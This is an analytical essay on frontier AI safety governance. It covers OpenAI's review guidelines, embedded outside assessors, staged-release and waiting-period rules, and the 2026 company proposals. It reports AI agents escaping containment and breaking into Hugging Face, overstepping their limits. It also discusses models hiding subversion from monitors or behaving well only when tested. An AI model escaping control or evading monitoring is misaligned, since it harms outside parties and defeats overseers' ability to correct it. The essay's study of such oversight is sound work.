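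Giving each reviewer a veto puts the burden of proof on the training team, which has to convince all of them. Suppose there are three reviewers and each has a 50 per cent chance of spotting a certain flaw. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 87.5 per cent. But they work for the same company, read the same document and face the same pressure to proceed, so the true figure is probably closer to 50 per cent. The dissent report helps here because its author has a duty to look for reasons to stop.

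The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the account to the whole life of a model. A model starts in sealed research environments, then OpenAI employees use it for practical work, and then it is released to the public. It must pass a safety review before each new stage. In the research stage, when the model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. In the second stage, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, company messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, system-level controls and monitoring.

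The reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A model of uncertain alignment may pass while it is isolated and fail once it has internet access, so the company does not have to determine whether the model is safe in general. But weaker confidence in alignment at the research stage is acceptable only if containment holds. The model that escaped in September did so through a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses, and the pause that followed lasted 11 days, the Chinese site IThome reports.

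### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Under all these rules, OpenAI judges its own evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent assessors the same kind of access as an employee. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and Goodfire, which works on interpretability.

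Apollo is to have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Together, these claims outline a safety case without a number. The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection, because a record of no subversion is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed it. The claim about tests has a similar weakness, because a model could behave well when it recognises a test.

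Apollo gets selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data and evaluation results, records of flagged behaviour, and conversations with researchers. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined.

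The other assessments are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend about six weeks examining how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and how much they cover, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work.

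Critics doubt that this keeps Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI must approve in advance which employees Apollo's team may talk to, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, argues in the article that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

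Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, or because sharing it is technically infeasible. The article also describes the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which researchers spent six days on site. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement and reliability than people.

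The assessors can still change how much of OpenAI's account a reviewer should believe. A reviewer who has only that account must allow for evidence the company chose not to look for. METR can now look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Finding one would tell a reviewer more than finding none, because the search covers a single run and OpenAI agreed to its limits. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as Mowshowitz points out, although the argument now depends heavily on those rules.

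### Decision rules that need no absolute number

Developers also use rules that avoid the question of how large the total risk is. The table gives each rule in a strict form.

| Rule | Who has to show what | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an existing system | The developer shows that the new system adds no more than an agreed amount of risk | The old system stays in use |
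| Staged exposure | The developer shows that the present stage went well enough to widen access | Access stays as it is |
| Reversible steps | The developer shows that it would notice harm and could undo the step in time | The developer takes a smaller step |
| Capability limit | The developer shows that the model is below the limit, or that its safeguards are ready for the next level | Work stops at the limit |
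| Waiting period | Nobody has to show anything, but others have time to find a reason to stop | Work resumes when the period ends |

#### Comparison

Comparing two systems cancels out the unknowns they share, as in risk modelling, but still takes many tests. If two versions of a model each fail on average once in 1,000 tests, a developer needs about 26,000 tests of each to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, at 95 per cent confidence, that the new version fails no more than twice as often as the old one.

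Small permitted increases also add up. If each release may add 5 per cent to the risk of the one before, the risk doubles after about 15 releases, even though each one passed its comparison. Comparing every release with one fixed baseline avoids this, but somebody has to choose the baseline. Koessler and colleagues ask whether it should be the world without AI systems, with competitors' systems, or with the company's own earlier ones. If every company counts its rivals' expected models in the baseline, each can justify being reckless by predicting that the others will be. Koessler and colleagues also want regulators to state the permitted increase in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks.

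#### Staged exposure

In staged exposure, each stage provides evidence for deciding on the next. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs, according to Help Net Security.

The zero-failure bound limits how fast a developer can widen access. After n uses without a failure, the expected number of failures in the next n uses is below about three, at 95 per cent confidence. To keep that number below 0.1, the next stage could contain only about n/30 uses. Doubling access at each stage may therefore be acceptable if a failure means an embarrassing answer, but not if it means a disaster.

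A staged release can warn of a disaster only if its early stages reveal something milder, such as a near miss or a weak form of the dangerous ability. If the disaster itself would be the first visible sign, an early stage without problems is little reassurance. A public release also attracts attackers who had no access during internal use.

#### Reversible steps

Developers need less proof for decisions they can undo. OpenAI's Control Room system can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IThome. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project having its own off switch.

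Deciding to stop an agent takes far longer than stopping it. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, and staff then have another 30 minutes to check it before pausing the work. A harmful agent could therefore run for about an hour even if everyone follows the procedure. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents broke into Hugging Face more than a day after escaping, but an agent that copied stolen data within minutes would have done irreversible damage before anyone acted. Help Net Security reports that monitoring also adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers.

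### The November 2026 proposals

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for slowing down. Anthropic postponed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Business Standard, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It calls this waiting period experimental.

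Two weeks is enough for some testing. If each trial lasts a day, a developer would have to run about 214 at a time to complete the 2,995 that rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The wait would do little to slow development. If a company trained a frontier model every four months, and its researchers did nothing useful during the wait, two weeks would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent. They would keep working with the previous model, so the delay would be shorter. Anthropic does not have to show anything on the fifteenth day, so anyone who wants a longer wait has to make the case for it.

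Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level. Society could raise the limits as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people's own abilities develop. The burden of proof would fall on developers, and would extend beyond particular dangers such as cyberattacks.

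They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which records how well a model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gave the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is:

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower values. Developers can calculate perplexity precisely, but it measures general ability and gives no information about the chance of harm. According to the Greek site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its models' values, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

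OpenAI would therefore combine perplexity with other tests. For the first limit, it suggests that the safeguards developers have to show should centre on monitorability, because monitoring gets harder as models improve. Monitorability is how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This requirement is easier to test than a claim that a model is safe, because testers can plant misbehaviour and count how much the monitors catch.

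Neither company has settled how such rules would work across the industry. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It wants common standards partly so that companies which take more precautions do not fall behind, and it says its own pause in September hurt it competitively. OpenAI also says nobody should pursue systems that improve themselves without people "unless and until it can be done safely" (quoted in BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). This clearly puts the burden on companies, but without an agreed meaning for "safely", nobody can tell when a company has met it.

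### Do these rules suggest more confidence than anyone has?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, argues that company frameworks imply more confidence than the companies have earned. Publishing a threshold and a safeguard suggests that someone knows where the danger begins and that the safeguard would be enough, but for frontier models both are partly guesses.

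The events of 2026 give this charge some support. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and the company did not conclude that any model might have reached that level until 7 August. So when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the requirement did not apply to any model, including the internal research model that drove most of the attack.

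Holden Karnofsky, who has written extensively on such company commitments, argues for starting early with imperfect practice. Companies and regulators learn to set thresholds and judge safeguards by trying, and they can correct a flawed rule more easily than they can invent a good one in an emergency. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that the difficulty of choosing acceptable risks is a reason to begin the discussion sooner. The same events offer some support for starting early. OpenAI had already defined Critical when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met the definition, so it had a rule to apply in August. After the July incident, it wrote new rules for training.

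The two sides disagree mostly about what would happen without the framework. An imperfect framework is probably an improvement if companies would otherwise build the same models without any rules, but it could do harm if it reassures governments that would stop the work if given a more honest account of the uncertainty. One researcher, cited earlier, put the chance that companies will make high-assurance safety cases in time at less than 20 per cent, which suggests that the choice will more often be between weak assurance and stopping than between weak and strong assurance. A company can reduce false reassurance by publishing what it has not shown, as Apollo's reports are supposed to do for the questions they cover.

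The older worry about "paper safety" also applies to these rules, as does Feakins and colleagues' complaint that frontier safety cases come too late, at deployment. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer that complaint by asking for a case before training continues, and the dissent report and the vetoes let people inside the company object. The guidelines also require OpenAI to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents. But a dissent report can become routine, and a veto that nobody has ever used might mean either that the cases were sound or that the reviewers did not feel free to refuse. Outsiders could tell which if OpenAI published how many runs its reviewers stopped or sent back, and the contents of dissent reports on runs that later went wrong.
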